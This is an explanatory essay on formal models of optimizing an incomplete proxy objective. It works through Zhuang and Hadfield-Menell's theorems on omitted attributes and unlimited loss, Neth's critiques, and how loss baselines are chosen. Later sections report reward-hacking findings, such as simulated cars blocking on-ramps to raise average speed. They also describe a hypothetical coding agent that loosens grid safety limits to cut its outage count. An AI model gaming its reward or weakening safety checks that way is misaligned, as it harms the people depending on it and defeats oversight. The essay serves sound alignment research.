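# Utility assumptions that make optimizing an incomplete proxy arbitrarily costly

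## The model: an optimizer that sees only some of what matters

Proxy optimization means improving a simplified measure instead of the thing people value. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth lists examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, gross domestic product for welfare. Each measure leaves something out, but the omission may do little harm. A school that drills for tests may teach slightly less music and otherwise do well. In some formal models of artificial intelligence, however, a powerful optimizer with an incomplete objective eventually makes people worse off without limit. Which outcome to expect in a given case depends on assumptions about resources and the shape of people's preferences.

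Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) set out the main model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They first presented it in 2020 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The reviewers were mostly favourable, but the meta-review (NeurIPS, 2020) lists concerns, including that the results might not apply to real systems and that the conditions behind them were "not very transparent".

### Where the idea comes from

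Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why objectives are incomplete by comparing the designer of an AI system to someone drafting an employment contract. Neither can think of every circumstance in advance, and spelling out the ones they do think of takes effort. Some things can't be specified at all, because a court cannot verify them or no known learning technique can turn them into a reward. A designer may also leave a gap on purpose and plan to fill it when more information is available.

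The same paper cites a result from contract economics that already contains most of the mechanism. Suppose a worker divides a limited supply of effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. Tying pay strongly to the measurable task draws effort away from the other, so the employer may do better with weaker incentives than the measurements would allow.

Neth quotes a general point about optimizers that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made in the online discussion of Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Russell wrote that when a system optimizes a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* gives the example of maximizing the number of smiles by making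 each smile as small as possible.

Russell's "often" is an important qualifier. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that the claim is not obviously true. It is likely to hold when maximizing pushes the k variables to values they would never reach naturally, but it may not hold when those variables only have to reach some plausible setting. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes the first situation, because the model always treats more of every proxy attribute as better.

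### The parts of the model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L). Each number measures an attribute, an aspect of the world that the person cares about, scored so that more is better. An attribute can be as narrow as one person's well-being or as broad as the amount of beauty in the world. True utility, U(s), is a single number for how good the state is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that U is continuous (a tiny change in the world makes only a tiny change in utility) and strictly increasing (raising any one attribute while the others stay fixed always increases utility).

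The resource constraint is another function, C, and the world can only reach states where C(s) ≤ 0. C is also continuous and strictly increasing, so more of any attribute uses more of whatever is scarce. Each attribute i has a floor, bᵢ, the lowest value it can physically take.

The person can change the world only through an optimizer. The optimizer maximizes a proxy, Ũ, which depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). The rest are the omitted attributes. The optimizer starts from the status quo, s⁽⁰⁾, and moves the state continuously through feasible states until the proxy reaches its maximum. If the proxy has no upper bound, the optimizer keeps increasing it forever.

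The model assumes nothing else about the optimizer. It doesn't specify the optimizer's path or speed, so the results hold for any algorithm that finishes optimizing the proxy. As Neth stresses, this generality means the results concern only the long run. The model can't be used to predict whether problems will arise in a week or a century.

The model also leaves out uncertainty. It takes for granted that there is a correct way to trade one attribute off against another, which is a lot to assume when the attributes are the well-being of different people. It covers only proxies that depend on too few attributes, not those that have all the right attributes but the wrong weights.

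Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can total at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

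Assume all four floors are zero. They cannot be lower, because the square of a negative number grows as the number falls, so C would stop being an increasing function. The best feasible state then has every attribute at 5, for a true utility of 20. An optimizer that maximizes revenue plus engagement quality ends with about 7.07 of each and nothing of the other two, for a true utility of about 14.1.

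### A running example with two attributes

Two attributes, x and y, are enough to show nearly everything that matters. Suppose we have 100 units of some resource, such as hours, to split between them. The proxy depends only on x.

| Part of the model | Symbol | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | s₁, …, s_L | x and y |
| True utility | U | ½ ln x + ½ ln y |
| Resource constraint | C(s) ≤ 0 | x + y − 100 ≤ 0 |
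| Proxy | Ũ | x |
| Omitted attribute | – | y |
| Floors | bᵢ | small positive numbers |
| Status quo | s⁽⁰⁾ | (20, 80), where U = 3.69 |
| Optimum | – | (50, 50), where U = 3.91 |

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time its input doubles. It is undefined at zero, so the floors must be above zero.

A utility function gives the order of states and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, but its unit and zero point are arbitrary, so multiplying every value by ten or adding a thousand leaves the preferences unchanged. A utility of 3.69 therefore means nothing by itself. The gap between 3.69 and 3.91 looks small, but it is easier to judge in resources. An even split of (40, 40) also has a utility of 3.69, so the status quo is exactly as good as dividing 80 units evenly and throwing the other 20 away.

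Marginal utility is the gain in true utility from one more small unit of an attribute. For ½ ln x it equals 1/(2x). At the status quo it is 0.025 for x and about 0.006 for y, so a little more x is worth four times as much as the same amount of extra y. At (50, 50) both are 0.01, so no small transfer in either direction raises true utility and the even split is optimal.

The marginal utility of x falls as x grows. Going from 20 to 40 units of x adds 0.35 to utility, and going from 40 to 60 adds only 0.20. Economists call this diminishing returns, and mathematicians call a curve that flattens this way concave. With several attributes, concavity means that the utility of a blend of two states is never lower than the same blend of their utilities. Concavity is a natural assumption about most goods, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume it only later, when they turn to remedies.

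A utility function is unbounded below if it can fall below any given number. The logarithm is one example. The term ½ ln y is 0 at y = 1, −2.3 at y = 0.01, and −4.6 at y = 0.0001, and every further hundredfold cut in y takes off another 2.3. A steep slope does not by itself mean an unlimited fall, since the square root of y also gets steeper and steeper as y nears zero but never drops below zero. Some functions are bounded on both sides, such as the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) that Neth uses, which stays between 0 and 1 whatever z is.

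### Theorem 1: omitted attributes end at their floors

The paper's first result is a formal version of Russell's remark. It applies to any continuous, strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one of the L attributes. If the state converges to a point s∗ as the optimizer runs, then every omitted attribute k is at its lower bound there, so s∗ₖ = bₖ.

The proof is an exchange argument. In the running example, suppose the floor of y is 1 and the optimizer stops at (70, 30). Lowering y from 30 to 29 frees one unit of resource and leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on y. Using that unit to raise x gives (71, 29), which is feasible and has a higher proxy value. So (70, 30) does not maximize the proxy, and the optimizer cannot have stopped there. The same exchange is possible at every state where y is above its floor, so the optimizer can stop only at y = 1.

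The general version has the same steps. Suppose an omitted attribute k ends above its floor.

1. Lower it by a small amount ε that keeps it above the floor. Since C is strictly increasing, the new state falls strictly inside the resource constraint, and some slack appears.
2. Since C is continuous, some proxy attribute j can rise by a small amount δ without using up more than that slack.
3. The proxy ignores k and strictly increases in j, so its value has gone up.

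The supposed end point therefore did not maximize the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the optimizer finishes its job.

The exact form of the proxy doesn't change where the running example ends. The optimizer would push y to its minimum whether it maximized x, ln x or the cube of x. The argument does depend on a single constraint that links the attributes, so that resources taken from k can help raise j, and on the state eventually settling. If a proxy attribute can rise forever, there may be no final state, and then the theorem does not apply.

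The proof of Theorem 1 does not use true utility, U. Neth points out that the theorem therefore holds even when the proxy measures something people do not value at all and only believe to be correlated with what they value. But the theorem also cannot show that the outcome is bad, because it only locates the end point, and how good that point is depends entirely on U. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the end state "may not even be suboptimal".

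Neth gives a simple case where optimizing an incomplete proxy does no harm. True utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and x + y can be at most 5, so this time x is the omitted attribute. With both floors at zero, the optimizer sets x to 0 and y to 5, which gives a true utility of 10, the highest feasible value. Lowering the floor of x to −10 does no harm either. The optimizer then sets x to −10 and y to 15, and true utility rises to 20, which is again the highest feasible value. Each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the person would have made the same trade.

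The informal argument against incomplete objectives thus has two premises. The first is that optimizing the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its floor, which Theorem 1 proves within the model. The second is that this outcome is bad, which needs separate support. In the running example, the optimizer ends with y at its floor and x at 100 minus that floor. The size of the loss depends on how low the floor is and how U behaves near it. A second theorem in the same paper gives the condition under which the loss has no limit.

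## What the theorem on unlimited loss assumes and proves

Theorem 2, the main result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, gives a condition on U and C under which optimizing any incomplete proxy lowers true utility to any given level or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

### The statement

For a given utility level u, optimization is *u-costly* if two conditions hold on every path the optimizer can take. If the proxy converges to its highest feasible value, the limit of true utility U must be at most u. If the proxy only keeps returning towards that value and dips in between, U must keep returning to u or lower (lim inf U(s⁽ᵗ⁾) ≤ u). Because U might fluctuate forever and have no limit, Neth restates the definition with lim sup, the highest level to which U keeps returning.

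The theorem also needs the compactness condition, which requires that for every level u, the states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u form a set that is closed (it contains its own edge) and bounded (it fits inside a large enough box). The set is always closed because U and C are continuous, so only boundedness has to be checked. Loosely, moving the world too far in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. The condition applies to every state with C(s) ≤ 0, even those where an attribute is below its floor, which is physically impossible.

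The running example satisfies the condition. At u = 0, the set contains the states where x + y is at most 100 and the product xy is at least 1. Neither attribute can exceed 100 or fall below about 0.01, so the set is bounded, and the same reasoning works at every other level. (Strictly, the theorem assumes that U has a value for every list of real numbers, and the logarithm has none at or below zero. The argument still works if lowering a floor means moving it towards zero.)

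According to Theorem 2, the compactness condition holds if and only if:

- for every utility level u,
- for every continuous, strictly increasing proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes,
- and for every omitted attribute k,
- there is a threshold B such that optimization is u-costly whenever the floor bₖ is below B.

The threshold comes last in the list, so it can depend on everything above it. It can also depend on the floors of the other attributes, which the proof holds fixed. The statement covers every omitted attribute, so a low floor on any one of them is enough.

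### Why compactness makes every incomplete proxy costly

The proof builds on the exchange argument behind Theorem 1. It fixes the level u, the proxy, the omitted attribute k and the floor of every attribute except k.

1. Call a state acceptable if it meets the resource constraint, respects the other floors and has a true utility of at least u. If no state is acceptable, true utility is below u whatever the optimizer does, and the proof is finished.
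2. Otherwise the acceptable states form a compact set. A continuous function always reaches a maximum on such a set, so some acceptable state s∗ has the highest proxy value of them all.
3. Apply that exchange to s∗, lowering k slightly. If the floor of k is below its value in s∗, the result is a feasible state with a higher proxy value.
4. So at least one feasible state beats every acceptable state on the proxy. An optimizer that finishes its job must pass the best acceptable proxy value, and every state beyond that point has a true utility below u.

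Step 2 needs compactness because without it the proxy might keep rising through acceptable states forever, with no highest value to exceed. The proof uses the assumptions that C and the proxy are strictly increasing, but not the assumption that U is.

The threshold B is the amount of k in s∗. In the running example, suppose u is 3.69, the utility of the status quo. The acceptable state with the most x is then (80, 20), which is exactly as good as (20, 80). So B is 20, and if y can fall below 20, maximizing x leaves people worse off than they started. For a lower u, y must be able to fall further to guarantee that maximizing x pushes utility below u.

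| Utility level u | Acceptable state with the most x | Threshold B for the floor of y |
|---|---|---|
| 3.69 | (80, 20) | 20 |
| 2 | (99.45, 0.55) | 0.55 |
| 0 | (99.99, 0.01) | 0.01 |
| −2.3 | (99.9999, 0.0001) | 0.0001 |

### Why some proxy escapes when compactness fails

For the other direction, ignore all floors and suppose that the set of acceptable states at some level u is not compact. The set is closed, so it must be unbounded. Some attribute k therefore tends to plus or minus infinity along a sequence of acceptable states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that the optimizer can increase forever while visiting those states.

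If k grows without limit, the proxy is k itself. To move from one acceptable state to the next, the optimizer first lowers each attribute to the smaller of its values in the two states, then raises the attributes that need to rise. Every intermediate state is feasible because C is increasing. True utility may fall below u during a move, but it is at least u at each acceptable state, so it never stays below u permanently.

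If k instead falls without limit, the proxy, which depends on all the other attributes, rises along the sequence. Neth's linear example, with U = x + 2y and x + y ≤ 5, shows how this can happen. The states (−6, 5), (−96, 50) and (−996, 500) all meet the constraint and have a true utility of 4. The list can continue forever, so the set of states with a utility of at least 4 is unbounded. The proxy y omits x and rises along the list. An optimizer that maximizes y also uses the spare resources, and true utility goes up.

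This half of the proof has two problems. The optimizer's path goes to infinity, which any finite lower bound would prevent, so the argument applies only where there are no such bounds. When k falls, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also have to extend their proxy from the listed states to all others, and the theorem they use guarantees that the extended proxy is continuous but not that it is increasing. Neither problem matters for predicting harm, which requires only the step from compactness to costly optimization.

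### What the order of the quantifiers leaves open

Neth objects that the theorem does not show that true utility falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell hold U and C fixed and lower the floor until optimization becomes costly, but in a real case the floors are already set. The theorem proves that optimization would be costly if a floor were low enough. Whether a real floor is that low is an empirical question.

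Neth's example has U = x + y, the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, floors at zero and the proxy x, so the feasible set is compact. If the world starts at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4, the optimizer ends at about (4.25, 0), with a slightly higher true utility of 4.25. Neth writes, "The lower bound rescues us." For u = 4 the threshold B is about −0.26, which is below the actual floor of zero. If y could fall to −1, the optimizer would end at a true utility of about 3.29, which is worse than the start. Even with the floor at zero, the same optimizer does harm if the world starts at (3, 3), where true utility is 6.

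The damage also has a limit in any world where every attribute has a fixed floor. Since U is strictly increasing, no state is worse than the one with every attribute at its floor. If both floors in the running example are 1, that worst state has a utility of 0, so true utility can't drop by more than 3.69 from the status quo. The optimizer stops at (99, 1), where true utility is 2.30, a drop of only 1.39. "Arbitrarily costly" therefore describes a series of worlds with lower and lower floors. A single world can produce unlimited loss only if at least one attribute has no floor.

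Short summaries of the result tend to omit this qualification. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the supplement to the conference paper, presents compactness as the key criterion. The later version adds a low floor as another, but still describes the optimizer's states as "unboundedly undesirable in the limit". The abstract of Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), attributes the problem to "incompleteness and shared resources" and mentions neither floors nor the shape of utility.

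*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier work as finding conditions under which every proxy that lacks an attribute is catastrophic. In that paper's framework, a catastrophic proxy drives expected true utility to its lowest feasible level. Theorem 2 does not prove anything that strong. In the running example, true utility ends at 2.30, while the lowest feasible level is 0.

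Cross and colleagues also prove their own result for bounded sets of feasible states, which fixed floors usually produce. The proxies it covers depend on every attribute, but possibly with the wrong trade-offs between them. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. For any given utility level, there is a proxy of this kind whose optimization is certain to bring true utility to that level or lower if and only if some efficient state has utility that low.

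In the running example, with both floors at 1, the worst efficient states are (99, 1) and (1, 99). The proxy 100x + y depends on both attributes, yet maximizing it leads to (99, 1), just as maximizing x alone does. Maximizing 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln y, which also has the wrong weights, leads to (60, 40), where true utility is 3.89 and the best possible is 3.91. So leaving y out guarantees the bad end point, but including it with the wrong weight does not always lead there. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they show only that bad proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

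### Which utilities and constraints satisfy the condition

A NeurIPS referee paraphrased Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper in terms that sound almost tautological: moving arbitrarily far must eventually ruin utility unless it is possible to move arbitrarily far without ruining it. This paraphrase is a little harsh, since the theorem also covers every proxy and every path, but the compactness assumption does already imply most of the conclusion. Compactness is also hard to check directly, and Proposition 1 gives more concrete sufficient conditions for it.

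They rely on the idea of *sensitivity*, which is an attribute's marginal utility divided by its marginal resource cost. It measures how much true utility one more small unit of resource would add if it went to that attribute. In the running example each unit of x or y costs one unit of resource, so sensitivity equals marginal utility. Compactness holds if all of the following are true:

- **Falling sensitivity.** The sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute grows, and it tends to zero. Putting more and more resource into one attribute therefore yields less and less, while each unit taken from another attribute costs at least as much as it did at the start. Diminishing marginal utility can produce this pattern, and so can rising marginal cost.
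- **Separability.** U and C are both additively separable, so each is a sum of terms that depend on one attribute apiece. The sensitivity of y then depends only on the amount of y, and no quantity of x can make a loss of y matter less. The referee called this "an incredibly strong assumption".
- **Minimum marginal cost.** The marginal cost of every attribute stays above some fixed positive number η. Each unit of an attribute that the optimizer gives up then frees at least η units of resource, so an attribute that falls forever frees an unlimited amount.

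The proof is easiest to follow if we measure each attribute by its cost rather than its amount, so that zᵢ is the term for attribute i in the sum C. The resource constraint is then linear, because it requires only that the zᵢ add up to at most zero. The slope of true utility with respect to zᵢ is the sensitivity of attribute i. Since sensitivity never increases, U is concave in these units. The minimum marginal cost ensures that every zᵢ can range from minus infinity to plus infinity.

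Let a be the smallest sensitivity of any attribute at the starting state, and let b be half of a. Suppose the optimizer takes a total of N units of resource away from some attributes.

1. Every unit it takes away lowers true utility by at least a, so the total cost is at least aN.
2. The other attributes can absorb those N units plus whatever slack the constraint had at the start.
3. Sensitivity tends to zero, so once an attribute has grown enough, each further unit of resource adds at most b. The total gain is therefore at most bN plus a constant.
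4. True utility falls by at least (a − b)N minus a constant. Since a is larger than b, a large enough N takes it below any level u.

States with a utility of at least u must therefore have a limited N. The resource constraint then limits how far any attribute can have risen, so the set of these states is bounded. This argument also closes a gap in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof, which covers only straight lines leading away from a starting state. An irregular set can contain only a finite stretch of each such line and still extend to infinity along a curve. The bound on N avoids this problem because it applies to every state in the set.

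The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In Neth's example with the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, the marginal cost of x shrinks towards zero as x falls, so there is no minimum marginal cost, yet compactness holds. In other cases, the lack of a minimum marginal cost does break compactness. Suppose U is the sum of two S-shaped curves, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), and the constraint is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 10. The utility and constraint functions are both separable, and the sensitivity of x is 1/(1 + eˣ)², which falls towards zero as x grows. But lowering x without limit frees only a limited amount of resource, and true utility never drops below zero. Neth objects more generally that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower bound.

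The referee also wondered whether the results for separable functions were just "nonlinear warps" of results for linear utility, and suspected that this was not quite true. The change of units supports that suspicion, because measuring attributes by cost makes the constraint linear but leaves utility concave. If utility were also linear, compactness would fail.

### One harmful proxy does not require diminishing returns

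A proxy can still be unsafe when the compactness condition fails. In the linear example, the sensitivities are always 1 for x and 2 for y. Maximizing y is therefore harmless, but maximizing x loses two units of utility for every one it gains, so true utility falls without limit as the floor of y falls.

We can show the effect of diminishing returns by keeping the constraint x + y ≤ 5 and changing true utility to −e⁻ˣ − 2e⁻ʸ. Each term flattens near zero when its attribute is plentiful and drops steeply when the attribute is negative. This function meets all the conditions of Proposition 1. The table gives the final true utility for each proxy. The two utility functions use different scales, so only the direction of change within each column is meaningful.

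| Floor of the omitted attribute | Linear U, maximize x | Linear U, maximize y | Curved U, maximize x | Curved U, maximize y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| −5 | 0 | 15 | −297 | −148 |
| −10 | −5 | 20 | −44,053 | −22,026 |

With linear utility, a designer who knew which attribute was worth more per unit of resource could include that one and leave out the other. This fails with the curved function, whichever attribute the designer includes. No matter how much more valuable y is at the start, its sensitivity eventually drops below that of x, and an optimizer that maximizes y still keeps taking resources from x.

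With equal weights, U = x + y. If the constraint is still x + y ≤ 5, every state that uses all the resources has a true utility of 5. Neither proxy can cause a lasting loss of utility, because each unit the optimizer moves from one attribute to the other is worth the same in both.

The same comparison gives a more exact test than Proposition 1. Suppose U and C are separable, sensitivities never increase as attributes grow, and the cost of each attribute is unbounded in both directions. Then compactness holds exactly when, for every pair of attributes, moving resources from one to the other eventually starts to reduce utility. The linear example meets this condition for moves from y to x but not for moves from x to y. Checking one particular proxy therefore requires looking only at the exchanges it encourages. Diminishing returns or rising costs become important for the broader claim that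 every incomplete proxy is harmful.

### The assumptions together

The requirement that C be strictly increasing is easy to overlook. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content-recommendation example violates it, although they state that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2. Its sum-of-squares constraint stops increasing below zero, so pushing diversity or well-being below zero would free no resources. The optimizer leaves both at zero, and true utility ends at about 14.1 however low the floors are, so any loss from a good starting point is limited.

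| Assumption | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute | Lowering an omitted attribute may free nothing that the proxy can use, so the optimizer may have no reason to lower it. |
| The proxy is strictly increasing in its own attributes | The proxy may reach its maximum with resources to spare, and the optimizer can then stop before it harms anything. |
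| The optimizer carries on until the proxy reaches its highest feasible value | It may stop while true utility is still above u. |
| U is strictly increasing | Compactness still leads to costly optimization, but the proof of the converse no longer works. |
| Compactness | Some incomplete proxies may do limited harm or none. Others may still do unlimited harm, as in the linear example. |
| The floor of some omitted attribute is below the threshold B | True utility may end above u, or even above its starting level, as in Neth's example that starts at (2, 2). |
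| Sensitivities never increase and tend to zero | Some exchange may stay worthwhile forever, and a proxy that encourages it does no harm. |
| U and C are additively separable | One attribute can change the sensitivity of another, so Proposition 1 no longer applies. Compactness may hold or fail. |
| Marginal cost stays above a fixed positive number | An attribute that falls forever may free only a limited amount of resource, and the loss of utility may then be limited too. |

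## Choosing what the loss is measured against

Whether optimization counts as "costly" depends on what the outcome is compared with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define u-costly optimization by comparing the outcome with a fixed utility level. Elsewhere in the same paper they compare it with the initial state, and when they discuss remedies they also ask whether it is the best feasible outcome. If true utility falls without limit, the outcome falls short in all three comparisons. If fixed floors limit the fall, the comparisons can give different results.

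### Two kinds of proxy loss

Neth measures loss against either the status quo or the optimum. *Actual proxy loss* is true utility before optimization minus true utility after it. *Ideal proxy loss* is the highest feasible true utility minus true utility after optimization.

In one example, true utility is x + y and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing x leads to about (4.25, 0), where true utility is 4.25. The best feasible state is about (3.32, 3.32), where true utility is 6.64, so the loss measured against that state is about 2.4.

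| Status quo | True utility before | True utility after | Loss against the status quo | Loss against the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 2.4 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | −0.25 (a gain) | 2.4 |

The optimizer does the same thing in both rows. The status quo is feasible, so the loss against it cannot exceed the loss against the optimum. The two losses differ by how much the starting point could have been improved, which is 0.64 at (3, 3) and 2.64 at (2, 2). Measuring loss against the status quo can therefore make a poor proxy look helpful when the starting point is bad.

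The loss against the optimum can also grow without limit while nobody becomes worse off, because it includes missed gains. In the linear example, with true utility x + 2y and the constraint x + y ≤ 5, maximizing x with the floor of y at zero leads to (5, 0) and a true utility of 5. Lowering the floor of x, the proxy attribute, raises the best feasible utility from 10 with the floor at 0 to 20 at −10 and 110 at −100. The loss against the optimum rises from 5 to 15 to 105, but the optimizer still ends at (5, 0). People who started at (2, 1), with a utility of 4, gain 1 in every case.

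### Conditions that guarantee a loss

Neth proposes two conditions that he thinks describe proxy failure better than compactness does. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. By Theorem 1, the optimizer ends with every omitted attribute at its floor. Under Minimal Balance, that state can't be optimal, so the loss against the optimum is positive.

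One argument for the condition is an analogy to bargaining. Each attribute is like a party negotiating over a fixed supply of resources. The proxy corresponds to a settlement that suits only some of the parties, whereas a reasonable settlement for everyone would not leave all the others with nothing.

*Actual Balance* is stronger than Minimal Balance and implies it. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor in the status quo, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the status quo. This guarantees a positive loss against the status quo. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its publication count. Publishing more papers might make up for each being slightly less significant, but if significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers would make the department's research as good as it is now.

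In the table above, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but fails at (2, 2), because the best feasible state with y at zero has a utility of 4.25, which is lower than the utility at (3, 3) but not lower than the utility at (2, 2). With one proxy attribute and one omitted attribute that starts above its floor, Actual Balance holds exactly when optimizing the proxy does harm.

With more attributes, the proxy can do harm even when Actual Balance fails, because the condition is applied to each omitted attribute separately and misses harm that comes from losing several. In the content-recommendation example, the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. If only content diversity or only community well-being is zero, the other three attributes can still reach 5.77 each, for a total of 17.3. A status quo with all four attributes at 4 has a utility of 16, so Actual Balance fails. But the optimizer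 reduces both diversity and well-being to zero and ends at 14.1, a loss of 1.9.

Both conditions come close to assuming what they are supposed to prove. Their advantage over compactness is that they apply to the lowest values attributes can actually take, so one could try to judge, in a real case, whether the world would be worse than today if one attribute fell as low as it can go and everything else were as good as the remaining resources allow. They also allow utility functions with a lower bound, which compactness excludes.

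Compactness and Minimal Balance are logically independent. The S-shaped function of x + y violates compactness, but its best feasible state is still (3.32, 3.32), and Minimal Balance holds whichever attribute the proxy omits. Neth gives an example where compactness holds but Minimal Balance fails, with true utility x + 2y, the constraint 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and floors at zero. Raising x uses up so much of the limit of 20 that x is zero in the best feasible state, so optimizing a proxy that omits x reaches the optimum.

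### How the scale of utility affects the verdict

The conditions also differ in how much they assume about the numbers that represent utility. Neth proves three results about which changes of scale preserve each condition.

| Condition | Changes of utility scale it always survives |
|---|---|
| Compactness | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant |
| Actual Balance | Any change that keeps the order of states |
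| Minimal Balance | Any change that keeps the same states at the top |

Whether there is a loss relative to the status quo depends only on how states are ranked, but its size and whether it has a limit depend on the utility scale. The running example shows this most clearly when we convert utility into resources.

In this example, a state (x, y) is exactly as good as an even split of 2√(xy) units. An even split is the best use of any budget, so 2√(xy) is the smallest budget that could have made people equally well off. The status quo of (20, 80) is worth 80 units, and the optimum is worth the full 100. The next table gives the results of maximizing x with different floors on y.

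| Floor of y | True utility after | Loss of utility against the status quo | Equivalent budget after | Loss of budget against the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 1.39 | 19.9 | 60.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 3.69 | 2.0 | 78.0 |
| 0.0001 | −2.30 | 5.99 | 0.2 | 79.8 |
| Approaching 0 | Falls without limit | Grows without limit | Approaches 0 | Approaches 80 |

The equivalent budget is 2eᵁ, so it ranks all the states in the same order as U. But it can't fall below zero, so the loss can't exceed 80 units against the status quo or 100 against the optimum. Even an unlimited loss of utility corresponds to losing at most the whole budget, which is still very bad but is finite and can be compared with other losses.

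The loss is unlimited if we measure it by how much x people would need to make up for y being stuck at its floor after optimization, even though the amount of the original budget wasted is limited. At y = 1, people would need 1,600 units of x to be as well off as they were in the status quo. At y = 0.01, they would need 160,000, and the amount grows without limit as the floor falls toward zero.

U and the equivalent budget rank outcomes that are certain in the same order, so the choice between them matters only when there is risk. Suppose an optimizer will probably take the world from the status quo to the optimum, but might leave y at its floor. People who maximize expected U would accept up to about a 14 percent chance of failure if the floor is 1, but only 3.6 percent if it is 0.0001, and the limit shrinks towards zero as the floor falls. For people who maximize the expected equivalent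 budget, the limit is 25 percent if the floor is 1 and never drops below 20 percent, however low the floor is. To find out whether a loss is unlimited in a sense that should affect decisions, we would need to know which gambles people are willing to take.

Comparing the proxy directly with true utility is less informative. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines a proxy gap, the proxy's value minus the true value, and warns that this gap changes with the proxy's units. At (99, 1) in the running example, the gap is 96.7 if the proxy is x and 2.3 if it is ln x, although both proxies lead to that state. The gap can also rise while true utility improves, as it does when Neth's optimizer starts at (2, 2) and the gap goes from −2 to 0.

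### Baselines in recent formal work

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking by comparison with the status quo. It studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high reward. The status quo is a *base policy*, such as an ordinary style of human driving. A proxy reward has to correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The paper's reason for this definition is that the designer may then be better off just using the base policy.

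In their traffic simulation, the proxy rewards a high average speed, while the true reward depends on commuting time. The trained cars block the on-ramps to keep the highway flowing freely. In their pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, so it is incomplete in much the same way as the proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The researchers also trained policies on the true reward itself, so both kinds of loss can be calculated. The first three columns of numbers are median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better.

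| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward | Loss against the base policy | Loss against the true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 55.10 | 56.45 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 17.31 | 26.92 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 526.4 | 555.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | 3.51 | 6.19 |

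Optimizing the plain proxy produces a loss against both baselines in every row. When a penalty for straying from the base policy is added, the result depends on the baseline. In the pandemic simulation, the best policy with this penalty scored −10.24, which is 2.02 better than the base policy and 7.59 worse than the policy trained on the true reward.

The optimum may be unknown, which makes it hard to measure a loss against. In the tomato-watering task, the researchers included a policy trained on the true reward as an upper bound. It scored 8.54, but the best penalized policy scored 9.17, so training on the true reward had evidently not found the optimum. In practice, the loss is often measured against the best policy anyone has found so far.

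*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the base-policy threshold and notes that it is less strict than a 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues. Under the 2022 definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. A proxy can be hackable in this sense and still lead to a good outcome.

A single baseline gives no sense of how bad a loss is. If a robot knocks over a vase, the result is worse than if nobody had used the robot, but it isn't a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, therefore use two baselines:

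- **Contemporary value** is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or people's preferences. They picture an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The result is roughly the status quo.
- **Primordial value** is the best expected true reward from a highly capable agent whose reward function contains no information about the environment or people's preferences. Such an agent may rearrange the world thoroughly for the sake of an arbitrary goal.

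Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two. One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. In this example, contemporary value is the value of running the grid as people run it now. If the agent's reward depends on the number of outages, it may loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, which lowers the count but risks a major blackout. True reward in this model always lies between −1 and 1, so the loss from a catastrophe is always bounded.

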